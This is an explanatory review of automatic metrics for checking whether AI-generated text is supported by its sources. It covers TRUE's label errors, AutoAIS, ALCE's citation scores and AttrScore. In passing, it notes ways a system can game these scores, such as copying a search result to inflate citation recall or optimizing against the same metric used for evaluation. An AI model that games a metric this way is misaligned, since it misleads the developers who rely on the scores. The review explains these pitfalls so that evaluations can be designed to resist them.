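All three methods also did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens (roughly, words), although their ROC AUC stayed respectable. For the entailment model and Q2, it was above 82.5 even on sources longer than 500 tokens. It is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to length. Sources average 318 to 548 tokens in the summarization datasets and fewer than 60 in all the others, so nearly all the long sources in this comparison belong to summaries, which may be harder to check for other reasons.

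In 35 of the 80 cases where all three methods disagreed with the human label, the researchers decided that the methods were right. They also found wrong labels in 27 of the 100 cases where only some methods disagreed with the label, and in 10 of 100 examples drawn at random. They concluded that a high rate of labeling errors is typical only of difficult examples, but 10% is still a lot for a test set. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker will appear to be about 90% accurate, and small differences between good checkers mean little.

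### Rechecking the labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), from the Technion and Google Research, examined the labels more systematically in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They took 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets and had four language models label them. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers rated the example again without seeing the verdict or the label, then discussed any disagreements. They found errors in 21.2% of the labels in BEGIN, 16.9% in MNBM, 8.1% in VitaminC and 6.2% in PAWS.

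One BEGIN error concerns the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016". The source identifies Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year, so the researchers changed the label from inconsistent to consistent. Under AIS, the sentence would pass only if the earlier conversation made clear who "she" was.

The corrections changed the ranking of checkers. GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 81 to 93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth. It had trained on other examples from the same four datasets, so it had probably learned some of their labelling mistakes and lost credit for repeating them once the researchers corrected the test.

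The procedure favours language models because the researchers rechecked only labels that conflicted with the models' combined prediction. Every correction therefore moved a label towards that prediction, and errors that the models shared with the original annotators went unnoticed. Still, the researchers judged the conflicting cases blind, and GPT-4o, which was not used to flag them, also gained ten points.

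Tests with more recent models have raised similar doubts about two other TRUE datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) compared the labels in both datasets with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Their published percentages imply that they reversed 22 labels in QAGS-C, or about 9% of that dataset, and 78 of the 100 they reviewed in SummEval.

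This is weaker evidence than the blind review. The reviewers saw each model's verdict, its explanation and the words it flagged, which Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge may have swayed them. They also relied on their own ideas of what a hallucination is. Even so, the reviews are consistent with the original finding of 10 errors in 100 random examples. Both suggest that researchers should inspect the labels before treating a modern checker's disagreement with TRUE as a mistake.

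### Training data that overlaps with the test

Developers outside Google soon adopted TRUE as a test set, but many also wanted to train on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS because they are large and their labels suit the task. Even if a checker is trained and tested on separate parts of FEVER, it can learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as the way its annotators phrase false claims, that don't help it check a chatbot's answers. Its FEVER score will then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar text.

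SummaC, for example, was level with the entailment model on the nine datasets in the average, but it scored 97.9 to the entailment model's 88.3 on VitaminC, part of which was in SummaC's training data.

Zha, Yang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, trained a model called ALIGN on 28 datasets, including FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, and tested it on TRUE and other benchmarks (*Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, 2023). In a side experiment, they trained one small version on NLI data alone and another with fact verification and paraphrase data added. The added data mostly helped on tests of the same kind. The average score rose from 65.3 to 83.0 on fact verification and from 69.3 to 92.4 on paraphrases, but only from 69.0 to 70.1 on NLI, and it fell from 56.0 to 53.6 on question answering.

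ALIGN grew out of AlignScore, a checker that some of the same researchers had published earlier in 2023. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text into sentences. It scores each sentence against the chunk that best supports it, then averages the scores. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi at Amazon reran AlignScore on all eleven TRUE datasets for *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) and got an average of 86.2. The average was 82.0 without FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, which they left out to show how AlignScore does on less familiar data.

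The drop alone doesn't prove a leak, since those three datasets may be easier. A comparison with the 2022 entailment model, which trained on none of them, is more informative. AlignScore leads that model by 3.1 points on all eleven datasets but by only 1.2 on the other eight, so much of its apparent advantage came from datasets it had trained on.

AlignScore also made some elementary mistakes despite its high average. Wang and colleagues found that it accepted a claim that misspelled Marie Louise, Napoleon's wife, as "Mari Louze". When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about mountains, the claim's score fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

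Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented generation software, left out the same three datasets when it tested its first open hallucination detector on TRUE. The model card lists all three as training data and gives a ROC AUC of 0.872 without them. That is well above AlignScore's 0.820, but Vectara doesn't say on the card whether it averaged the results from the other eight datasets or pooled their examples. If it pooled them, more than half would come from DialFact.

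IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of models that detect several kinds of risk, left out only two datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.854 on the other nine. The original average left out the same two datasets, so the scores are easy to compare. The IBM model beat the 2022 entailment model but fell just short of the 86.0 that Honovich and colleagues got by averaging three methods.

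Google's own follow-up, *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), used only TRUE's five summarization datasets for evaluation. It used a 540-billion-parameter language model to label 1.4 million summaries written by other models, then added these to the training data of an 11-billion-parameter entailment model. The entailment model's average score on the five datasets rose from 82.7 to 87.8, higher than the 84.9 of the larger model that supplied the labels.

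Similar source material may have contributed to that gain, since the training summaries and some of TRUE's summaries are of CNN/DailyMail articles. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 examples, the new data added 6.8 points on tests with CNN/DailyMail articles but only 1.0 on tests with XSum articles. Gekhman and colleagues still count the XSum gain as a success, because several rival ways of making training data lowered the XSum results.

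These scores come from different selections of datasets, so ranking them directly would be misleading. For each score, the last column below gives the 2022 entailment model's average on the same selection, calculated from the original results.

| Checker | TRUE datasets included | ROC AUC | 2022 entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, as rerun by Wang and colleagues | All 11 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
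| AlignScore, as rerun by Wang and colleagues | 8, without FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| Vectara's first open model | 8, without FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS | 87.2 | 80.8 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion parameters | 9, without FEVER and VitaminC | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| TrueTeacher | 5, summarization only | 87.8 | 82.7 |

### TRUE in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use TRUE's datasets and conversion rules, though not always accurately. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) follows TRUE in using SummEval's consistency ratings to test a hallucination detector, but gives the share of consistent summaries as 33.2%, which is the figure for FRANK. The correct figure for SummEval is 81.6%.

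Some developers now compare new checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a newer collection that includes errors from more recent language models. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses it to compare a small checker with others, including version 3.3 of IBM's Granite Guardian, which averages 76.5%. That score can't be compared directly with the 0.854 that IBM's model scored earlier on TRUE, because the examples are different and the 76.5% is balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

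Vectara's page for *hallucination_evaluation_model* now offers version 2.1 and no longer links to the TRUE paper. The 0.872 score belongs to the first version, so users of version 2.1 need new evidence of how well it works.

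## AutoAIS and citation scoring with an entailment model

AutoAIS uses an entailment model instead of a person to judge whether a source supports a statement, as AIS requires. Google researchers created the method in 2022 to test systems during development. ALCE, the Princeton benchmark for answers with citations, uses the same model to compute its citation scores, which researchers still use in 2026.

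### From question and answer to hypothesis

A short answer such as "25 years old" can't serve as a hypothesis until someone combines it with its question. Bohnet and colleagues gave their entailment model the question and answer together, but their paper does not include the wording that joined them. Anyone repeating the measurement has to write a template. For the Harrison case, it might produce this:

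> Premise: George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His debut solo album, Wonderwall Music, came out in November 1968.
>
> Hypothesis: The answer to the question "How old was George Harrison when Wonderwall Music came out?" is "26".

The entailment model is a version of T5, which generates text. Its developers trained it to write "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "0" if it does not. Bohnet and colleagues calculate the probability that it would write "1" for each answer. A system's AutoAIS score is the share of its answers that reach their cutoff of 0.5, so an answer at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99, and an answer at 0.49 counts as zero.

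AIS raters ignore relevance, so they pass a well-supported answer to the wrong question. Including the question in the hypothesis, as above, would probably make the same answer fail, because the passage doesn't support it as an answer to the question asked.

### RARR and the first version

The name AutoAIS comes from *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that takes text from any language model, searches the web for evidence about it, and revises whatever the evidence contradicts. The researchers measured how much of the revised text the evidence supported, using human ratings for their main results and an automatic substitute, "auto-AIS", during development.

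Their texts were several sentences long, so they dropped the AIS rule that one unsupported detail fails the whole output. Raters judged each sentence separately, and the score was the average. The automatic version follows the same plan. For a text y and a set A of up to five evidence snippets,

auto-AIS(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ max over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

where NLI(e, s) is the model's probability that snippet e entails sentence s. Each sentence gets the score of its best snippet. As with SummaC, a correct sentence can score badly if its support is spread over several snippets.

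Because the formula averages probabilities without a cutoff, unsupported sentences can add to the score. Suppose the evidence supports 20 of 100 sentences, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of those and 0.25 to each of the other 80. The average probability is 39%, whereas a cutoff of 0.5 would give a score of 20%.

Auto-AIS exceeded the human score in 17 of the 18 before-and-after comparisons in the paper's main results. The gap was largest for answers by Google's PaLM model checked against evidence that LaMDA had gathered, where auto-AIS was 39.5% and human raters found 18.3% of the content supported. On 450 examples, the Pearson correlation between the automatic scores and the human labels was 0.74, and Gao, Dai and colleagues noticed that auto-AIS had some tendency to accept sentences that people had rejected.

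Auto-AIS was better at measuring improvement. Auto-AIS and human scores for support both rose after editing in all nine combinations of editing system and dataset. For example, RARR's edits to the PaLM answers raised auto-AIS by 9.3 points and the human score by 8.0.

"AutoAIS" refers to several calculations, and two AutoAIS scores are comparable only if they come from the same one. Bohnet and colleagues took the name from *RARR* but added the cutoff and judged each short answer as a whole. In ExpertQA, a later set of questions, AutoAIS is the percentage of sentences that citations support. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes this measure as similar to ALCE's citation recall.

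### Which model does the judging

Both Google studies used the entailment model that Google later released as *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, which is newer than the one scored in the *TRUE* paper. The two models have the same architecture and size, but the older one was trained on Adversarial NLI and the newer one on a mixture of six other datasets: the inference datasets SNLI, MNLI and SciTail, plus FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS.

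The older model's results on TRUE therefore don't apply to the newer model, and anyone testing the newer model on TRUE should leave out the last three of those datasets.

This mistake is easy to make because many researchers call the checkpoint "TRUE". The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), for example, does so when it describes ALCE. A reader who looks up the reference will find a benchmark paper that evaluates a different model.

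### What AutoAIS leaves out

AutoAIS omits the interpretability stage, in which raters judge a text without seeing its source. The entailment model receives the text and its source together and can use one to fill gaps in the other.

Gao, Dai and colleagues partly made up for this. Before scoring a sentence, they used a separate model to rewrite it so that it made sense on its own, based on the question or conversation and the rest of the text. The result is close to the explicature in the AIS definition. The rewriting model can also mark a sentence as impossible to rewrite, but the auto-AIS formula doesn't account for this. The human procedure for *RARR* was also looser than the original. Raters could see the evidence from the start but were told to ignore it while working out what the text meant. They marked incomprehensible sentences as unsupported instead of recording them separately.

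AutoAIS also replaces five raters' judgments with a single score. When raters split three to two, their disagreement shows that the case is difficult. A probability near 0.5 shows that the model is unsure, but it may be unsure about different cases from the ones that divide people.

Third, the flag for items that nobody can fairly judge is lost. The entailment model returns a probability for any text, and if the probability for such an item is low, it counts against the system that wrote the answer.

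### AutoAIS against human raters

Bohnet and colleagues measured the combined effect of these changes on a simple task. Their systems gave short answers to questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and cited a Wikipedia paragraph for each. For every system in the human evaluation, trained AIS raters judged the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Five raters judged each answer, and the majority decided the verdict.

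The well-known system-level correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human scores comes from this comparison. AutoAIS is a better guide to attribution on this task than the usual alternative, exact match with a stored reference answer, which had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human scores. For instance, exact match rejects "Julie Kavner" as the voice of Marge Simpson because the reference is "Julie Deborah Kavner".

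Despite the high correlation, the scores themselves differ for some systems. The table shows the best system of each type by human rating.

| How the system works | AutoAIS | Human AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers from them | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Answers from memory, then finds a source with a neural search model | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Answers from memory after seeing a few examples, then finds a source by keyword | 41.9% | 48.6% |
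| Generates an answer and a web address, then picks a paragraph by keyword | 41.5% | 46.0% |

AutoAIS scores the best system about the same as human raters do but underrates the weaker ones, by almost seven points in one case. The human scores have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

The full results suggest that AutoAIS's error depends on the search method. Compared with human raters, AutoAIS underrated all seven systems that used keyword search, by 2.3 to 7.0 points. Its scores for the ten that used neural search ranged from 0.8 points too high to 3.2 too low. Bohnet and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and the systems differ in other ways. But two of them gave identical answers and differed only in how they searched for a source. Switching from keyword to neural search raised the AutoAIS score by 8.2 points and the human score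 by 3.3. A developer relying on AutoAIS would have chosen the better search method but expected more than twice the benefit that human raters found.

Bohnet and colleagues don't give figures for the much weaker correlation on individual questions, but they released the ratings, so others can calculate it.

### Why the metric shouldn't choose the passages

Two further systems in the study retrieved 50 passages for each question and cited the one with the highest AutoAIS score. Human ratings improved from 65.5% to 71.4% for the system that retrieves before answering and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the one that answers first. But both systems received lower human ratings than their AutoAIS scores would predict, based on the trend among the other systems.

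This is expected when choosing the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that none of the 50 passages supports an answer, and that the model wrongly accepts an unsupporting passage 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one passage, and so reports the answer as supported, is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since similar passages will often cause similar errors, but choosing the highest score still favours passages that the model overrates.

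Bohnet and colleagues therefore left the AutoAIS column blank for these two systems and reported only human ratings. They urge others not to use AutoAIS both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Developers can still use it for improvement if they measure the result another way.

Gao, Dai and colleagues point out that an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the text with any retrieved document, since a document supports itself. They therefore also measured how much of the original text the editor preserved.

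### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

AutoAIS, as Bohnet and colleagues used it, checks one answer against one passage. Longer answers often have several citations, some of which may be useless. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) developed ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) for these cases in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need several facts; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. Systems must find 100-word passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each sentence, or for each item in a QAMPARI list.

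The entailment model is Google's released checkpoint. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model classifies text P as entailing sentence s, and 0 otherwise. Let C be the set of passages that s cites.

Citation recall asks whether the citations support the sentence between them:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

An answer's score is the average of its sentences' scores. Joining the passages lets a sentence draw on several of them, which the *RARR* formula does not allow. A sentence with no citation scores 0, even one that needs none, such as "I'm happy to help". Gao, Yen and colleagues accept this because they found that almost all the sentences in their systems' answers gave information.

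Citation precision looks for useless citations. A citation c is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

(a) φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence by itself

(b) φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other passages support it without c

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision of an answer is the average score of its citations.

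Suppose both sentences of the Harrison answer cite the same passage, which gives his birth date and the album's release date. If the model does the subtraction correctly, the scores are:

| Sentence | Entailed? | Recall | Precision of its citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "George Harrison's first solo album was Wonderwall Music." | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| "It was released in November 1968, when he was 26." | No | 0 | 0 |
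| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The whole answer would score zero under AIS. Recall and precision are equal here because each sentence has exactly one citation, so the second score adds no information.

The second sentence also shows a problem with dropping the interpretability stage. ALCE's formula uses each sentence as written, without replacing pronouns such as "it" with what they refer to. Suppose the system had written only "It was released in November 1968" and cited a passage about the Beatles' White Album, which came out the same month. The passage isn't about *Wonderwall Music*, but the entailment model could easily treat "it" as meaning the White Album and accept the citation.

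Precision becomes informative when a sentence has several citations. For example, the correct sentence "Harrison was 25 when Wonderwall Music came out" might cite a biography that gives his birth date, a music page that gives the release date, and a page about Liverpool football club. Together they support the sentence, so recall is 1. The biography doesn't support it alone, but the other two pages don't support it without the biography, so that citation counts. The same is true of the music page. The football page doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other two pages are enough without it, so it is irrelevant and precision is correctly 2/3.

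If a second biography with the same birth date replaces the football page, neither biography supports the sentence alone, and removing either one leaves the sentence fully supported. Both therefore count as irrelevant under the rule, and precision falls to 1/3. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They didn't want to penalize writers for citing more sources than necessary. The rule avoids this when a redundant source supports the whole sentence, but it can fail when redundant sources support only part of it.

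Human raters can avoid the problem by judging whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues knew of no model that could recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. The choice of rule can greatly change the precision score. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), one GPT-3.5 system had a precision of 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one, while its recall differed by less than three points.

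ALCE also measures fluency and correctness, partly to stop systems from gaming the citation scores. On ASQA, an answer that copied the first two sentences of the top search result had a citation recall of 98.7%, but it contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

### How well ALCE matches its annotators

Gao, Yen and colleagues hired annotators to check citations from three systems on samples from ASQA and ELI5. The annotators judged whether a sentence's citations together fully supported it, then rated each citation separately. A citation counted towards human precision if the sentence had full support and the citation gave at least part of that support. In the table, "best of four" means the system generated four answers and kept the one with the highest ALCE citation recall.

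| Dataset and system | Human recall | ALCE recall | Human precision | ALCE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA, ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| ASQA, Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT, best of four | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| ELI5, Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

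The automatic and human averages are very close except for the recall of the best-of-four systems, where the automatic score is inflated, as it was in the Google study. Choosing the best of four did improve recall on both datasets, but ALCE overstated the gain. On ASQA, recall rose by 8.6 points according to ALCE and 4.6 according to human judges. The gap was smaller on ELI5, where ALCE found a gain of 10.2 points and human judges found 8.9.

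Unlike Bohnet and colleagues, the Princeton team also published agreement on individual judgments. For recall, ALCE matched the annotators 85.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.698. This agreement is near the lower end of the range for AIS raters on support, though the measure, texts and people differed. ALCE flagged 82.3% of the sentences whose citations the annotators considered insufficient, and the annotators agreed with 84.2% of its flags.

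Precision was less reliable, with 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.525. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. Gao, Yen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inability to detect partial support, which would also explain why ALCE's precision is slightly below the human figure in five of the six rows.

These figures cover three systems from 2023 and two kinds of question, and may not hold elsewhere. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found that one standard entailment model's ROC AUC ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.90 across four sets of labelled answers.

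### ALCE's scoring in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have kept both the formulas and the entailment model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, trained small models to find and correct their own citation errors, and scored them on ALCE with an 11-billion-parameter T5 entailment model. Their best model on ASQA scored 84.9 on citation F1, which combines recall and precision.

Keeping the same judge lets researchers compare new results with old ones, but old baselines can then stay in use. The GPT-4 score of 71.9 in the FineRef comparison matches the result of combining the recall and precision that Gao, Yen and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023. Beating that score is weak evidence of how FineRef compares with the best models of 2026.

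Peng and colleagues largely follow the advice to separate training from evaluation. They used a different consistency checker, from Zha and colleagues, to label citation errors and reward corrections. But the separation is incomplete because the Zha team's checkers and Google's checkpoint were all trained on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. If the two models make the same mistakes, a model trained to satisfy one may also score too high on the other.

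F1 can also obscure important differences in recall and precision. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested an add-on for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model that supplies citations for another model's answers. For answers by Llama 3.1 70B, the add-on's citations had an F1 of 59.8, compared with 59.7 for Llama's own. The add-on had lower recall (54.8 compared with 61.4) but higher precision. Llama did better by the standard of Gao, Yen and colleagues, who consider recall more important than precision because an unsupported sentence is worse than an unnecessary citation.

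Others keep the formulas but use a different entailment model, perhaps partly because Google's checkpoint is a download of about 45 gigabytes. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the much smaller DeBERTa-v3-base to study the effects of shortening retrieved passages before a language model reads them. One method replaced the passages with summaries about 8% as long. On ASQA, this method's citation precision was 0.86 when DeBERTa checked answers against the summaries, but 0.12 when it checked them against sentences from the original passages.

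To score the second case, Mody's software had to match each summary to original sentences, and it found no match for more than half of the summaries, so the gap doesn't prove that most of the citations were false. Still, the result shows that the score depends heavily on which text is used as the premise. If a summary introduces an error and the answer repeats it, a check against the summary will rate the answer as fully supported.

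Mody repeated the test with Google's checkpoint on 100 ASQA questions and got 0.78 and 0.13, so the smaller judge alone does not explain the gap. However, both judges were trained on FEVER and MNLI, and Mody had no human ratings to check either judge against.

The same study found a bug in an earlier version of Mody's code, which gave credit to a citation that supported a sentence by itself, even if the judge rated the sentence as unsupported by all its citations together. ALCE's rule requires that the citation support the sentence by itself and that all the citations together support it. Correcting the code lowered precision for uncompressed passages on ASQA from 0.56 to 0.51 and affected 98 of 944 questions.

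Those cases are logically inconsistent, because if one passage entails a sentence, adding another passage can't remove the entailment. Some may have occurred because the judge read at most 512 tokens and could have missed the end of a long premise. Others may be due to conflicting passages or to irrelevant text that affected the judge's output. These inconsistencies occurred on about a tenth of the questions, and the order of two checks in the code determined how they were counted.

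A third group of researchers checks citations claim by claim. ALiiCE, which *Large Language Model Sourcing* describes, divides each sentence into claims and calculates recall and precision for them. The second Harrison sentence would then get credit for the release date and lose it only for the age. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to split answers into claims and the entailment model from Gekhman and colleagues to judge them. That model also comes from Google but is not the ALCE checkpoint. Long documents don't fit into it, so the software divides them into chunks and accepts a citation if any one chunk entails the claim. As with the *RARR* formula, this can miss support spread across two chunks.

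*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts ALCE's citation scores to collections that contain more than text. Google's checkpoint accepts only text, so it cannot score citations to non-text sources.

The survey also mentions proposals to have general language models judge citations. These judges vary widely in ability. At CheckThat! 2026, a fact-checking competition, organizers scored citation recall and precision with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is very small by current standards. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes one team's entry, calls this judge generous and sensitive to surface patterns. Short, literal sentences usually passed when the source was long, but the judge rejected statements about the fact-check itself, such as the reviewer's name or the date. The team studied this behavior before designing its entry and states that "the scorer's mechanics,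 not fact-checking in general, determine our design choices".

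## AttrScore and the three-way judgment of cited references

ALCE scores a sentence zero whether its citation contradicts it or just lacks the information to support it. AttrScore, from Ohio State University, classifies these two failures separately.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, keep the "according to" test from AIS. Their judge receives a question, an answer and one reference, and decides which of three labels fits the answer according to that reference:

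- **Attributable:** the reference fully supports the answer.
- **Extrapolatory:** the reference doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the answer is right.
- **Contradictory:** the answer conflicts with the reference.

In one example, an answer gives German unemployment in 2020 as 4.31%, but the page it cites gives 3.81%, so the answer is contradictory. Another answer gives the average price of petrol in California as $6.34 a gallon. The cited article has a national average but no figure for California, so that answer is extrapolatory.

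AIS would fail both the extrapolatory and the contradictory answer without distinguishing them. Yue and colleagues argue that the distinction helps users know what kind of mistake to expect from a system and developers correct it. An extrapolatory answer may only need a better source, whereas a contradictory one suggests that the system misread or ignored its source.

Like AIS, AttrScore does not assess whether the answer is relevant to the question. It has no interpretability stage and no label for partial support.

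### The Harrison answer

Suppose the question is how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the system answers "26". A judge that only looks for a stated age in the cited reference will find none and label the answer extrapolatory. The correct label is contradictory, but the judge can find the conflict only by subtracting Harrison's birth date from the album's release date.

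The result also depends on how the evidence is divided. Yue and colleagues check one reference at a time and regard this as a basic task into which harder cases can be broken down. But if a biography gives the birth date and a music page gives the release date, neither page alone gives his age. Two separate checks would both return "extrapolatory", whether the answer was 26, which the pages together rule out, or 25, which is correct. ALCE's recall avoids this by joining the passages.

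### Prompting a judge or training one

The judge can be a general language model prompted with definitions of the labels. The wording of the prompt matters a lot. On answers from a search engine, ChatGPT got 45.1% of the labels right with the prompt written for AttrScore and 61.7% with a standard NLI prompt. Yue and colleagues averaged their main results over four prompts.

The other way is to train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* estimates that a prompted judge costs about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers the paper audits. Collecting human labels would have been expensive, so the Ohio State team adapted about 64,000 examples from existing datasets: 20,000 each from question answering, fact-checking and NLI, and 3,800 from summarization.

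Fact-checking and NLI labels convert easily. "Supports" and "entailment" become attributable, "refutes" and "contradiction" become contradictory, and "not enough info" and "neutral" become extrapolatory.

Labels from summarization datasets fit the three categories less well. The team labelled every incorrect summary in one dataset, FactCC, as extrapolatory, although a summary can be incorrect because it contradicts the article. In another, XENT, the team labelled details that the article doesn't support as extrapolatory if they were true and contradictory if they were false, so a model trained on those examples learns to judge truth as well as support.

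The question-answering datasets contain only correct answers with supporting passages, so the team had to create the errors. One question asks which apostle had a thorn in his side. The answer is Paul, and the passage traces the phrase to one of his letters. This gives an attributable example, which the researchers altered in three ways:

1. They replaced Paul with Phillip in the answer, to create a contradiction.
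2. They kept Paul in the answer but changed the passage to name John, which also creates a contradiction.
3. They kept the answer but swapped the passage for one about the letter thorn in Old English, to create an extrapolatory example.

The second alteration is a good test of whether a judge follows the reference, because Paul is the true answer and a judge that relies on its training will accept it. But none of the alterations produces an error like the one about Harrison's age, where the source never states the correct value. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors may be too simple and too similar.

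### Results in 2023

The team tested the judges on two new datasets. AttrEval-Simulation has about 4,000 examples made by the same method from six other question-answering datasets. AttrEval-GenSearch has 242 examples from New Bing, then Microsoft's AI search engine. For these, the researchers wrote new questions in 12 subject areas, took the first sentence of each response that answered the question, and labelled it themselves against its reference.

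The table gives overall accuracy and the F1 score for contradictions. F1 combines the share of real contradictions that the judge detects with the share of its contradiction verdicts that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 100.

| Judge | Bing, accuracy | Bing, contradiction F1 | Simulated, accuracy | Simulated, contradiction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 85.1% | 45.0 | 55.6% | 23.2 |
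| GPT-4, with three worked examples | 84.3% | 53.3 | 60.0% | 31.3 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 55.0% | 20.6 | 43.2% | 17.9 |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 75.2% | 44.4 | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa (330 million parameters), fine-tuned | 49.8% | 25.2 | 65.0% | 54.6 |

GPT-4 was easily the most accurate judge on the Bing examples, but it was hardly better than the fine-tuned Flan-T5 at recognizing contradictions. On the simulated examples it did worse than RoBERTa, a much smaller model, although the team tested GPT-4 on only 500 of them to save money. RoBERTa had trained on errors generated the same way as those in the simulated test, and its advantage disappeared on real search results. Scores on the simulated test therefore seem to reflect familiarity with the method as well as skill at checking references.

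The paper gives GPT-4's accuracy on the Bing set as 85.1% in the results table but as 81% to 83% in the text discussing it. The higher figure fits the paper's error analysis better. It corresponds to 206 correct labels out of 242, which leaves 36 mistakes, and the percentage for each type of error corresponds to a whole number of those 36.

If these results come from a single run, as the figures suggest despite the averaging over prompts, only one breakdown of the mistakes fits the published F1 scores. In that breakdown, GPT-4 correctly identified nine contradictions, and 22 of its 36 mistakes were missed or falsely reported contradictions. The test set therefore contained at most 31 contradictions, too few for poor results on them to lower the overall accuracy much.

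GPT-4 confused the two error labels in 15 of its 36 mistakes. Merging them into "not attributable", as in AIS, would leave 21 mistakes, an accuracy of 91% and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81. On these examples, GPT-4 was good at the yes/no question from AIS but much weaker at the distinction that AttrScore added.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

In 11 of the 36 mistakes, GPT-4 missed a difference in detail, such as a date or a number. In eight, it misunderstood the labels or the logic behind them. Five involved what Yue and colleagues call symbolic operators, such as the difference between "equal" and "approximately equal". In the remaining 12, it missed clues in the context or didn't base its verdict on the reference, possibly because it relied on its own knowledge.

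Answers that nearly match their reference can be hard to label. In response to a question about Amazon salaries, Bing said that a software engineer there earned an average of $131,930 a year, according to the job site Indeed. The reference, also from Indeed, gives $132,147. GPT-4 labelled the answer attributable because the figures were "very close", but the researchers labelled it contradictory.

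The answer clearly fails the AIS test, since the source doesn't give that figure. Whether it contradicts the source is more debatable. The question was about 2022, but the reference is an estimate based on the 12 months to April 2023, so both figures could be correct for their own dates. Harrison's age is not debatable in this way, and a judge that treats 26 as close enough to 25 is wrong.

ChatGPT's mistakes were cruder. One answer put Norway's coastline at 100,915 km, while the reference gave just over 25,000 km. ChatGPT accepted the answer and said the reference contained the 100,915 km figure. It did not, so an automated judge's explanation also needs to be checked against the source.

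### How far the tests support replacing raters

Yue and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could reduce the work of human annotators but may not be accurate enough for practical use. That caution is justified. The 91% yes/no accuracy is similar to the rate at which pairs of AIS raters agreed on support, but the Bing labels are the researchers' own, not majority votes of trained AIS raters. The paper reports no agreement figures for these labels, so it's hard to tell how many of the 36 mistakes involved borderline cases.

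The printed annotation guidelines also swap the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory". The examples below the definitions use the labels correctly, so the swap is probably a mistake, but anyone who reuses the guidelines will need to correct it.

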